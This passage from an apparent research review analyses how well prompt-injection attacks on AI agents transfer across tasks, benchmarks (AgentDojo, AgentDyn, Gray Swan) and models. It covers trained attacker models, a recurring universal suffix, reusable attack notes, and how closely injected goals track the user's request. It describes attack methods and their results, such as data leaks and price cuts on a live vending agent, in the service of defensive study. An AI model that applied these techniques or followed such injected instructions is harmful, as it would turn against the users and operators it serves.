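Chen and colleagues think that covering more tasks may lower success on each one. The results fit that explanation, but the 16 test tasks again include the source tasks, so the rates don't measure success on new tasks alone. The results also cover only one goal in one suite, which is limited evidence on whether more source tasks help.

### The suffix that kept coming back

AutoInject repeatedly produced variants of one suffix, a meaningless string of mostly unrelated words. The most successful variant worked on 70 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 with GPT-4o-mini, across all of AgentDojo's suites. Chen and colleagues present it as a universal attack.

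The benchmark has 949 pairs, so 70 is only 7.4%. The stock wrapper alone succeeded on about 224 pairs with Gemini and about 217 with GPT-4o-mini. It also succeeded more often without the suffix than with it on the other four agent models for which the paper gives counts.

If the researchers tested the suffix on all 949 pairs, adding it seems to have made the wrapper considerably less effective. But the 70 may count only the pairs on which the suffix turned up during the search and succeeded. Its success rate would then be unknown, as it is for the winning templates in the Gray Swan competition.

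The differences between variants are also hard to interpret. One variant differs from the most successful one by a single short word, yet its count on Gemini is 16 instead of 70. The agent may be extremely sensitive to that word, or AutoInject may have produced one variant more often than the other.

In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested that the recurring words might exploit patterns in the agent models' training data, where formal or religious language could go together with compliance. In the later version, they add a more ordinary explanation, that the words may come from a few example suffixes in the generator's instructions, which they got by asking Claude. The generator is also given the best suffix found so far, so a phrase that succeeds once has a good chance of appearing again.

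The repeated appearances are therefore not independent discoveries of a weakness that many models share. Retraining the generator with different examples would show whether the same words reappear. Testing the resulting suffixes on every pair, alongside the bare wrapper, would show whether they help at all.

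## Attacker models trained on one domain and tested on others

The comparison of AutoInject and RL-Hammer used only eight test pairs, too few to compare one domain with another. Other researchers have trained an attacker model on a single suite and tested it on hundreds of cases outside that suite. Their results are much more informative, although most of the published averages include the training suite.

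### From Workspace to the rest of AgentDojo

*PISmith* uses reinforcement learning to train a separate four-billion-parameter attacker model for each agent model. The researchers trained the attackers on AgentDojo's Workspace suite and tested them on the whole benchmark, with ten texts for each case.

| Agent model | Best stock attack | PISmith, ASR@1 | PISmith, ASR@10 | Lowest possible ASR@10 outside Workspace |
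|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% | 0% |

The paper gives no results by suite, and its overall rates include the Workspace tasks used for training. The last column is a lower limit on the success rate outside Workspace, calculated by assuming that the attack worked on every Workspace pair in the 949-pair version of AgentDojo. On GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the attacks must have worked on at least about half the pairs in the other suites. On GPT-5-nano, they may not have worked in the other suites at all. The first version of AgentDojo would give higher limits for the other two models but not for GPT-5-nano, because Workspace makes up 38% of that version's pairs, enough to account for every success on GPT-5-nano.

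The researchers then added tasks from the GitHub suite of AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, to the training set. ASR@10 on AgentDojo against GPT-5-nano rose from 38% to 75%. Even if the new attacker succeeded on every Workspace pair, it must also have succeeded on at least 39% of the pairs in Banking, Slack and Travel, none of which it had trained on. The improvement may come from the greater variety of training tasks or from the larger number of them. Replacing some Workspace tasks with GitHub tasks, while keeping the total fixed, would separate the two effects.

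A test on text tasks shows that the training method matters too. The researchers trained PISmith and RL-Hammer on the same 100 question-answering examples, against the same defended model, then tested both on that dataset and twelve others, including summaries, code and long documents. PISmith's ASR@1 was 94% on the training dataset and averaged 86% on the others, while RL-Hammer's was 78% on the training dataset and averaged 46% on the others. Both faced the same test tasks, so task difficulty alone can't explain RL-Hammer's larger drop. But the model under attack only had to write text, and the attacker's goals were of the same few kinds throughout, such as promoting a product or inserting a phishing link.

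### How AgentDyn differs from AgentDojo

AgentDyn has 560 cases across three suites. Li and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same suite, as in AgentDojo.

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Cases | Tools | Average steps per user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 20 | 9 | 180 | 34 | 6.3 |
| Daily Life | 20 | 10 | 200 | 27 | 6.3 |
| Shopping | 20 | 9 | 180 | 39 | 9.3 |

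Li and colleagues' tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, which take about 3.5 steps on average, and the agent has more tools to choose from. It also can't plan the whole job from the user's request. While buying something, for example, it may have to log in with a code that arrives by email. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring the agent to plan as it goes, whereas all 60 of theirs do.

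Every AgentDyn task also includes at least one helpful instruction in outside content, such as a request to log in before checking out, so an agent that ignores all such instructions would fail the user's task. AgentDyn places the attacker's text only where an outsider could plausibly put it, which on a web page means an advertising banner. AgentDojo, by contrast, sometimes places it in the main text of a harmless person's website.

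The Daily Life, GitHub and Shopping suites all have tools for email, banking, the web, files and calendars. Daily Life has only these, while GitHub and Shopping each add tools of their own. An attacker trained on GitHub and tested on Daily Life therefore encounters new tasks and data, but no new kind of application.

Li and colleagues told agents in the system message to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. This instruction may make attacks easier, since it gives an agent one less chance to stop, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the AgentDojo experiments by Hofer and colleagues.

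### Why an attacker can fail to learn anything

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used AgentDyn to test how well an attacker trained in one domain works in others. They trained the attacker only in the GitHub domain, starting from the same small Qwen model as PISmith. Their main agent models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra.

PISmith and RL-Hammer attackers trained directly against either model had a 0% success rate in all three suites. Because these attackers also failed on GitHub, they had learned nothing that could carry over, so their zeros in Daily Life and Shopping aren't evidence of poor transfer.

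The cause is that GRPO and its variants learn nothing from a group of texts that all fail. Let $s$ be the chance that one text succeeds on a given case, and $K$ the number of texts in a group. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

This is zero when $s$ is zero, and very small when successes are extremely rare. For example, Yin and colleagues trained one attacker only against an easier model, and it failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra, ten for each GitHub case. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Even at that rate, only about one group in 75 would contain a success, assuming eight texts per group.

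Yin and colleagues avoided the problem by training each attacker against a series of increasingly resistant agent models on the same GitHub tasks. They stopped training one attacker after Luna and continued training the other up to Terra.

### From GitHub to Daily Life and Shopping

The last column of this table leaves out the suite used for training.

| Attacker and agent model | Measure | GitHub | Daily Life | Shopping | Published average | Average without GitHub |
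|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna attacker on Luna | ASR@1 | 75.7% | 74.4% | 47.8% | 66.3% | 61.8% |
| Luna attacker on Luna | ASR@10 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Terra attacker on Luna | ASR@1 | 80.3% | 75.9% | 51.8% | 69.6% | 64.5% |
| Terra attacker on Luna | ASR@10 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Terra attacker on Terra | ASR@1 | 29.2% | 17.9% | 7.9% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
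| Terra attacker on Terra | ASR@10 | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% | 45.0% | 38.7% |

The published averages weight each suite by its number of cases. With the same weights, the ASR@1 on Terra without GitHub is

$$\frac{200\times 17.9+180\times 7.9}{380}\approx 13.2\%.$$

Attacks on Luna worked almost as often in Daily Life as in GitHub. On Terra, the success rate was more than a third lower in Daily Life than in GitHub. So how much the success rate drops in a new domain depends on the agent model as well as the domain.

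Success was lowest in Shopping on both models. Its tasks are the longest, and it includes shopping tools that never appeared in training. The suite may also be hard to attack in general. The stock attack failed completely on most of the models in the study, but on Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, a model trained to resist injections, it worked in 3.9% of GitHub cases, 6.0% of Daily Life cases and 0.6% of Shopping cases. Nobody had tuned the stock attack to GitHub, so its low rate in Shopping suggests that part of the trained attacker's drop comes from the suite's difficulty. Training an attacker on Shopping would show how much of the drop that difficulty explains.

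The GitHub rates also come from the same 180 cases the attackers trained on, so the drop to Daily Life combines the effect of new tasks with the effect of a new suite. If Yin and colleagues had held back some GitHub tasks, they could have measured the two effects separately.

Some cases remained hard even after training. Against Terra, the attacker broke 58.3% of GitHub cases within ten attempts. If every case had a 29.2% chance of success on each attempt, it would have broken about 97%, so its successes must be concentrated in certain cases. The success rate on Shopping is 54% of the GitHub rate by ASR@10 and 27% by ASR@1, so an attack can seem to carry over better when the attacker gets more tries.

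Letting the agent reason for longer made little difference. When Yin and colleagues raised Terra's reasoning effort from low to high, ASR@1 fell from 18.3% to 15.1% in Daily Life and from 9.4% to 6.7% in Shopping, but it didn't fall in GitHub. Longer reasoning might help more against attacks from another domain, but the differences are too small to be sure with only one trained attacker.

### A new domain and a new agent model

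Yin and colleagues also ran the Terra attacker on models it had never trained against. Each cell gives ASR@1 and then ASR@10, in percent.

| Agent model | GitHub | Daily Life | Shopping | Average without GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 80.6 / 94.4 | 67.7 / 97.0 | 66.2 / 94.4 | 67.0 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 41.4 / 80.0 | 67.4 / 97.5 | 36.1 / 82.8 | 52.6 / 90.5 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 23.1 / 46.7 | 14.4 / 35.5 | 5.1 / 25.0 | 10.0 / 30.5 |
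| GPT-6-Luna | 48.2 / 80.0 | 14.4 / 47.0 | 2.4 / 15.0 | 8.7 / 31.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 11.0 / 25.6 | 4.3 / 20.0 | 4.9 / 20.0 | 4.6 / 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 17.6 / 43.9 | 5.5 / 20.5 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 3.0 / 12.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.9 / 16.7 | 0.3 / 2.5 | 0.7 / 3.3 | 0.5 / 2.9 |

Before training, even with ten attempts, the same Qwen attacker never succeeded on five of the first six models and succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on Muse-Spark-1.2. It had the same information about each case, so the later successes must come from the training. The trained attacker remained effective on several unrelated models, unlike most of the optimised strings in earlier experiments.

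The suite used for training wasn't always the easiest to attack. On the SecOPD model, the attacker did much better in Daily Life than in GitHub. On GPT-6-Luna, its ASR@1 was twenty times higher in GitHub than in Shopping. Similarity to the training tasks may help the attacker, but it can't be the only factor.

The GPT-6-Luna results also show that it is risky to add up the losses from a change of model and a change of domain as if they were independent. The attacker succeeded more often against GPT-6-Luna than against Terra on GitHub (48.2% versus 29.2%), but less often in the two new suites (8.7% versus 13.2%). Which model appears more vulnerable to this attacker therefore depends on which cases are tested.

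On GPT-5.6-Sol, the most resistant model in its family, the published ASR@10 of 7.3% corresponds to 41 cases in which an attack succeeded, 30 of them in GitHub. Sol also completed 75% of the user tasks while under attack. But about 97% of the attack attempts failed, so the 75% figure mostly reflects runs in which the agent ignored the injection, and it gives almost no information about whether the agent still completes the user's task when an attack succeeds.

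Yin and colleagues next trained the Terra attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only GitHub tasks. Its ASR@1 rose from 23.1% to 83.8% in GitHub, from 14.4% to 57.3% in Daily Life and from 5.1% to 45.1% in Shopping. The combined rate for the two suites it was not trained on rose from 10.0% to 51.5%.

This is the study's best evidence that training in one domain helps in others. The test tasks and the agent model were the same before and after the extra training, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the rise. The attacker must have learned something about Muse-Spark-1.2 that was useful outside GitHub. Some of it also carried over to the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, where the attacker's ASR@1 over all three suites was 45.4%, compared with 6.7% without the extra training.

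### From AgentDyn to AgentDojo

The same attackers also worked on AgentDojo, although they were trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub suite. Yin and colleagues tested each attacker against the last target model used in its training. The stock attack and the untrained attacker failed in every suite.

| AgentDojo suite | Luna attacker on Luna, ASR@1 / ASR@10 | Terra attacker on Terra, ASR@1 / ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
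| Workspace | 32.6% / 61.6% | 3.4% / 17.7% |
| Banking | 52.6% / 83.3% | 5.5% / 26.4% |
| Travel | 36.1% / 84.3% | 8.1% / 36.4% |
| Slack | 82.3% / 100.0% | 57.1% / 91.4% |
| Overall | 41.7% / 72.5% | 10.4% / 29.9% |

The stock attack is a poor baseline. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained many newer models on widely used attack templates, including this one, so a 0% success rate may mean only that the model had already seen the text in training. The untrained attacker is a better baseline because it wrote new texts for the same cases and still failed.

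Slack has 11% of the pairs but accounts for about 61% of the Terra attacker's successful attempts. In the other three suites together, ASR@1 was about 4.5% and ASR@10 about 22%. Slack was also the easiest suite in earlier experiments with quite different attacks, so its high rate here doesn't necessarily mean that it resembles GitHub.

The paper gives the size of AgentDojo as 629 cases, but its overall rates match the average of its suite rates only if the suites are weighted by their case counts in the later, 949-case version. With the 629-case weights, ASR@1 would average 46.3% for Luna and 13.9% for Terra, because Workspace would count for less.

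The Terra attacker scored 10.4% on AgentDojo and 13.2% in the two new AgentDyn suites, so the change of benchmark seems to have made little difference. However, the two benchmarks are closely related. AgentDyn follows AgentDojo's design, and both include tools for email, banking, files and calendars.

It is also unclear which benchmark is harder to attack. Li and colleagues ran the stock attack on Meta SecAlign, another model trained to resist injections, and it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. If AgentDojo is also harder to attack when Terra is the target, the 10.4% may understate how well the attacker's skill carried over. An attacker trained on AgentDojo against the same model would provide the missing comparison.

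### New texts for every case

These experiments test whether a trained model's ability to write injections carries over to other domains. They don't test whether any single injection carries over, because the attacker model wrote ten new ones for each case. It received the user's task, the attacker's goal and a description of where the injection would appear. In the GitHub case that Yin and colleagues print, the injections mention details of the user's request, so they wouldn't fit most other users' requests.

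An attacker who plants text without knowing the user's task would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest. Researchers could estimate the difference by giving the attacker model no user task, or a plausible but wrong one, and running its texts on the same test cases.

The model may still have learned something fairly simple. Like RL-Hammer, it might use one pattern for every goal, though tailoring it more to the user's task. If so, a fixed wrapper taken from its attack texts could also carry over to other domains. Yin and colleagues don't report how varied the texts were or test such a wrapper.

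In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether individual attacks carry over between agent models. They trained an early version of their attacker against nine models, then ran the attacks that succeeded on each model against the other eight. These attacks often failed on the other models. The attacker had learned to find a different weakness in each model, so its skill was more general than the individual attacks it wrote. The experiment varied the agent model but not the task.

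### GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on

GPT-Red had much broader training than the GitHub attackers. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it on attacks through web pages, emails, code, images and other tool outputs. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

To test GPT-Red outside this training, they recreated scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the agent model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, states that the scenarios and goals differed from those in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

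The 13% figure for humans is hard to interpret. In the original competition, participants together successfully attacked even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 13% is therefore probably not the share of scenarios in which any human succeeded, unless OpenAI's copy of the scenarios is very different. It may be an average over individual human attacks, whereas GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting its final attack.

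Because GPT-Red had that access to GPT-5.1, it developed new attacks on the test tasks. Its 84% rate therefore measures how well a trained attacker works on unfamiliar tasks. It can't be compared directly with the rates from AgentDyn, because the attacker there wrote its texts without seeing how earlier ones had done.

Ordinary GPT-5.5 is a better comparison. It did about as well as the humans without access to the agent model, and much better with access. GPT-Red did better still with the same kind of access. So part of GPT-Red's advantage over the humans comes from being able to test drafts, and part comes from its training, which evidently helped on scenarios the training didn't include.

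Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on ten new scenarios in which it had to make a coding agent leak data. GPT-Red worked through them in a different set-up from the one used in training and could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. Over three runs, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. GPT-Red's training had included coding agents and data theft, so the test covered new scenarios within a familiar domain.

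The paper describes holding out the whole domain of agentic coding from the training of GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI was trying to protect. That result concerns whether a defence carries over to a new domain, not how well GPT-Red can attack one.

The test closest to real use involved an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation and then used them on the live agent. It achieved all three goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Moving from the simulation to the live agent was a much smaller shift than moving to a new domain, because OpenAI had built the simulation to match the real system closely and the goals stayed the same.

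### Reusing written notes

An attacker can also use written notes to carry over what it has learned, without changing the model's weights. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PIMiner that does this. After a round of attacks, a language model records which strategies worked, on which tasks and against which agent models. On a new case, the attacker model reads the most relevant notes, writes an injection and revises it up to nine times if it fails.

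PIMiner's AgentDojo test measures transfer to new agent models more than to new domains. The 20 training cases and 30 test cases came from the same four suites, and Workspace supplied 10 of the training cases and 17 of the test cases. None of the agent models in the table below were used in training. The other test used 20 scenarios from the Gray Swan competition for training and the remaining 21 for testing.

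| Agent model, not used in training | AgentDojo, ASR@10 | Gray Swan scenarios, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The test sets are small. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 30 cases for GPT-5.1 on AgentDojo, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 72%, and each result for Claude Opus 4.5 is a single success.

Wang and colleagues compare PIMiner's 53% on GPT-5-nano with PISmith's 38%, but the conditions were unequal. PIMiner trained on cases from every AgentDojo suite and used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its attacks, while PISmith trained only on Workspace and used a model with four billion parameters. PISmith was also tested on the whole benchmark, and PIMiner on only 30 cases. The comparison therefore can't show whether notes or trained weights carry over better.

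PIMiner also kept learning during the test, since it could revise a failed attack on the same case and use a summary of what had worked on earlier test cases. Wang and colleagues measured how much its memory helped by comparing the full system with an attacker that could only revise its own drafts. On the Gray Swan scenarios, the notes and the summary together raised average ASR@10 by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker model and by 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each also helped when used alone.

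Wang and colleagues then gave the notes to attacker models from other companies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, success against GPT-4o-mini rose from 3 to 11 of the 21 scenarios (14% to 52%), so the notes must contain something that a different attacker model can use. They could test whether the notes also help in a new domain by building them from three AgentDojo suites and trying them on the fourth.

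## How task similarity and domain shift change the success rate

An attack may succeed less often in a new domain because of the shift itself or because of the domain's difficulty. Few experiments separate these causes, but some published figures help distinguish them.

### Unfamiliar domains and hard domains

Hofer and colleagues planted a plain, unoptimised request. Because it wasn't fitted to any particular suite, its success rate gives a rough idea of how hard each AgentDojo suite is to attack. The request succeeded about 15% of the time on average across the three suites that supplied the source tasks and almost never in Travel, so difficulty alone lowered its success rate by about 15 points.

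The universal wrappers lost no more than the plain request did. Against Qwen3-4B, the GCG wrappers lost about 14 points in Travel and the TAP wrappers lost less than three. Travel's difficulty could therefore explain all of GCG's drop. The comparison is rough, because the plain request may fail in Travel for reasons that don't affect an optimised text. The comparison also doesn't explain the zero on GPT-5, since the figures for the plain request seem to come from Qwen.

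A suite can also appear safe because the agent often fails at tasks in it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts injections to each agent and defence, excludes the Workspace suite for this reason. In a preliminary run, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of Workspace cases, which the researchers attribute to the suite's long documents. An attack moved to Workspace would succeed much less often, even if the agent accepted every injected instruction.

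The difficulty of a new domain can affect an attack's success rate more than its distance from the training domain. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks did much worse on the same benchmark's Shopping tasks. But it did almost twice as well on AgentDojo's Slack suite as on the GitHub tasks.

### User tasks that leave the action open

Some suites may be easier to attack because their users leave more decisions to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn into three groups by hand:

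- In a fully specified task, the request contains the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to a given one.
- In a task with open parameters, the user names the action, but a file or web page supplies some details, such as the amount on a bill.
- In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

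Success was highest on action-open tasks. These are the rates for AgentDojo's stock attack in Banking, Slack and Travel, with no defence in place:

| User task | Cases | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-open | 24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Open parameters | 238 | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Fully specified | 127 | 43.3% | 36.2% |

An agent working through a to-do list has to treat the list's contents as instructions, so it can't easily tell an injected item from the others. It would have no such reason to act on what it reads if its task were only to change an address.

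However, the three groups are spread unevenly across the suites. Travel has 91 of the 127 fully specified cases and no action-open ones, while Slack has 15 of the 24 action-open cases and no fully specified ones. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect that Slack is easy to attack and Travel is hard. Banking is the only one of these suites with all three groups. In Banking, Ma and colleagues' own attack succeeded against Gemini in 66.7% of action-open cases, 23.2% of those with open parameters and 13.9% of fully specified ones. This is the same order as in the table, but the 66.7% figure comes from a single user task paired with nine attacker goals.

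AgentDyn provides better evidence, because its GitHub suite has five action-open user tasks. Attack success on these tasks reached 77.8%, while it never exceeded 25.4% on GitHub's fully specified tasks with any attack or defence. The order did not hold in Daily Life, where attacks against GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded more than 66% of the time in every group. According to the run logs, the agent made similar tool calls in every Daily Life group, so it encountered a similar amount of injected text. The order also disappeared in AgentDojo with three defences that restrict the agent's actions, where attack success did not exceed 11% in any group.

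The mix of user tasks can make two domains look more different than they are. If each group kept its GPT-4o-mini rate from the table in every suite, the stock attack would succeed about 67% of the time in Slack and 51% in Travel solely because the two suites have different mixes of tasks.

### How much of the success rate remains

Retention is the success rate in a new domain divided by the rate in the domain used for training:

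$$\text{retention}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(S\to T)}{\mathrm{ASR}(S\to S)}.$$

A retention of 1 means the attack succeeds equally often in both domains, and 0.5 means its success rate halves. Like the raw drop, retention reflects both the effect of the shift and differences in difficulty.

The table compares retention across ten agent models, using results from Yin and colleagues. Every row uses the same attacker, which was trained only on GitHub tasks and last trained against Terra. The last two columns combine Daily Life and Shopping, weighted by number of cases.

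| Agent model | ASR@1 in GitHub | Retention, Daily Life | Retention, Shopping | Retention, both | Odds ratio, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 80.6% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.3% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.2% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 41.4% | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.2% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
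| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 23.1% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 17.6% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 11.1% | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 11.0% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.9% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The row for Muse-Spark-1.3 corrects the paper's results for Daily Life and Shopping, which the paper appears to have swapped. The paper gives an ASR@10 of 23.5% for Shopping, which is exactly 47 of the 200 cases in Daily Life but not a whole number of the 180 in Shopping. The overall average is also correct only if the two suites' results are swapped. As printed, the figures would make this model a striking exception, with far higher retention in Shopping than in Daily Life.

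Retention in Shopping ranges from 0.02 to 0.87 across models, although the attacker and the test cases are the same. The loss between GitHub and Shopping measured on one model therefore cannot be applied to another.

Part of the loss in Shopping probably comes from a mix of user tasks that is harder to attack, but the mix doesn't explain the loss in Daily Life. Action-open tasks make up 25% of the user tasks in GitHub, 30% in Daily Life and 5% in Shopping, while fully specified tasks make up 35%, 15% and 40%. If only this mix mattered, and attacks succeeded more often on action-open tasks than on fully specified ones, as they usually do, retention would be above 1 in Daily Life and below 1 in Shopping. Retention was below 1 in Shopping, as expected, but it was also below 1 in Daily Life on nine of the ten models.

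Results from other attacks also suggest that Daily Life is fairly easy to attack. It was highly vulnerable in the GPT-4o-mini tests, and on the defended Qwen model the stock attack did better in Daily Life than in GitHub. If Daily Life is also easier than GitHub on the other models, the raw drop in success rate on Daily Life understates the transfer gap.

### Robust models don't always show a larger loss

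Retention does tend to be lower on models that resisted the attacker better in GitHub. The rank correlation between the GitHub success rate and retention in the two new suites together is about 0.70, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. But there are large exceptions:

- GPT-6-Luna was the third most vulnerable model in GitHub, but the attacker kept only 18% of its success rate in the other suites.
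- The Qwen model has special training against injections, and yet the attacker did better outside GitHub than in it.
- Gemini resisted the attacker in GitHub almost as well as Sol did, but its retention was 0.42, compared with 0.06 for Sol.

Using a ratio also creates part of the pattern. If a new domain makes every attack harder by the same amount, an attack that nearly always works can still succeed most of the time, while one that rarely works may lose most of its successes.

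Comparing odds, the number of successes per failure, partly corrects for this. From GitHub to Shopping, the odds fell from 4.1 to 1.1 on Luna, a factor of 3.8, and from 0.41 to 0.09 on Terra, a factor of about 4.8. These declines are fairly similar, although retention was 0.65 on Luna and only 0.27 on Terra.

The last column of the table gives the odds of success in the two new suites divided by the odds in GitHub. For six of the ten models, this ratio is between 0.37 and 0.49, even though their GitHub success rates range from 11% to 81%. Among these six, a model's robustness made little difference to the ratio. Qwen's ratio is far above this range, and the ratios for GPT-6-Luna, GLM and Sol are far below it.

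When the loss is measured by odds, the rank correlation over all ten models falls to about 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Several models also come from the same company, so there are fewer than ten independent observations. The data are therefore weak evidence that robust models cause larger losses in new domains. The loss seems to depend on the combination of model and domain. For example, developers may have trained some models more heavily against injections in shopping tasks than in coding tasks, but the study doesn't test this.

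Retention varies even for a single model. On Terra, retention in Shopping was 0.31 at low reasoning effort and 0.21 at high effort, although the GitHub rate hardly changed. Retention also changed when Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on GitHub tasks against Muse-Spark-1.2. It rose from 0.43 to 0.61 in the two new suites, but the odds ratio fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The attacker's success rate rose in all three suites, but whether it became more general, as retention suggests, or more specialised, as the odds ratio suggests, depends on the measure.

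### Four kinds of similarity

"Similar" can mean that two tasks share tools, that the injected text appears in the same kind of content, that the attacker has the same goal, or that the attacker's goal is close to what the user asked for. Two tasks can be similar in some of these ways and different in others.

The GitHub attacker succeeded more often in Daily Life than in Shopping on eight of the ten models, plausibly because GitHub also has the kinds of tools that Daily Life uses, whereas Shopping adds its own. But Shopping also has the longest tasks and the fewest action-open ones, and either could explain the difference. A better test would remove the extra tools from Shopping tasks that don't need them and change nothing else.

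The kind of content is equally hard to isolate. *INFUSE* (2026) reports success rates for individual tasks from 26,220 undefended runs with 19 models. Its tasks differ in their injection surfaces, which are the places where outside text can reach the agent. Each attack can run only on tasks that have the surfaces it needs, so different tasks faced different sets of attacks. The paper warns that the task, its difficulty and the attacks that suit it all vary together. Its comparison therefore doesn't show whether having more surfaces makes a task more vulnerable, nor would it show whether an attack carries over between similar tasks.

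An attack can fail even when the attacker's goal stays the same. AutoInject had a 1.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash with one fixed Banking goal.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested every pairing of seven user tasks with seven injected tasks, all of them text tasks. An attack that combined several techniques did best overall, but with GPT-4, a simpler attack did slightly better when the user wanted grammar correction and the injected task was to detect duplicate sentences. Testing every pair can separate hard user tasks from hard injected tasks. But the tasks aren't ordered by similarity, so the results can't show how quickly the success rate falls as the user task and injected task become less alike.

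### Goals close to the user's request

The fourth kind of similarity has received the most attention. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls the distance between the injected action and the user's task a hidden confound. In one of its scenarios, the user wants to thank someone by email, and the injection is an unrelated instruction to send a hidden copy to an outsider. Because the test scenarios don't control for this distance, the paper acknowledges that differences in success between its categories partly reflect task design.

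*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) uses cosine similarity to measure how close an injection is to the user's task and to the attacker's objective. The attacks corrupt a web agent's stored memory instead of a page it reads. On tasks where the attacker wanted private data, injections unrelated to the user's task never succeeded, while those that linked the task to the attacker's objective succeeded up to 53.3% of the time. To be most effective, an injection had to stay close to the attacker's objective as well as the user's task. But the injections also differed in style, which may have mattered as much as similarity.

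*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test. It compared injected goals close to the user's request with the usual unrelated ones. If the user wants to schedule a recurring payment, for example, a close goal is to change the date by one day, while an unrelated goal is to change the user's password. Some close goals made the result incorrect and others made it harmful. Each model faced three injections of each type per test case, and the results are attack success rates at three attempts (ASR@3).

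On text tasks from ten datasets, injections with incorrect goals succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than those with unrelated goals, depending on the model, and injections with harmful goals succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, unrelated goals succeeded in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 18.4% for harmful goals and 36.7% for incorrect ones. Incorrect and harmful goals, which are both close to the user's task, also succeeded more often than unrelated ones on the agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, for all seven models.

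To check that the close goals were closer, Gong and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign to calculate how likely the attacker's desired answer was as a response to the clean text task, compared with a correct answer. The median gap in average log-probability was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect goals than for unrelated ones, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful goals. This confirms that the groups differed, but the researchers only asked a language model to write goals that kept much of the correct answer. They didn't set a particular distance or vary it in steps.

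The close and unrelated goals also differed in ways other than closeness, especially on agent tasks. A close goal could count as achieved after one matching tool call, whereas an unrelated goal had to pass the original benchmark's check, which can require several actions. The researchers also discarded close agent goals that a test model failed to carry out when instructed to, but drew the unrelated ones at random from the benchmark. A password change may also look more suspicious than a wrong date, regardless of how far either is from the request. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded twice as often with incorrect goals as with harmful ones, so the type of goal probably matters as well as its distance.

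No study seems to vary task similarity by degrees while keeping difficulty the same. One could start with a single payment request and test attacker goals that are progressively less similar to it: a wrong date, a wrong payee, a second payment and an unrelated transfer. Each goal would need only one call to the same payment tool, and the agent would have to be able to carry it out as an ordinary request. Testing an attack developed for one goal on the others would show whether it transfers better to more similar goals.

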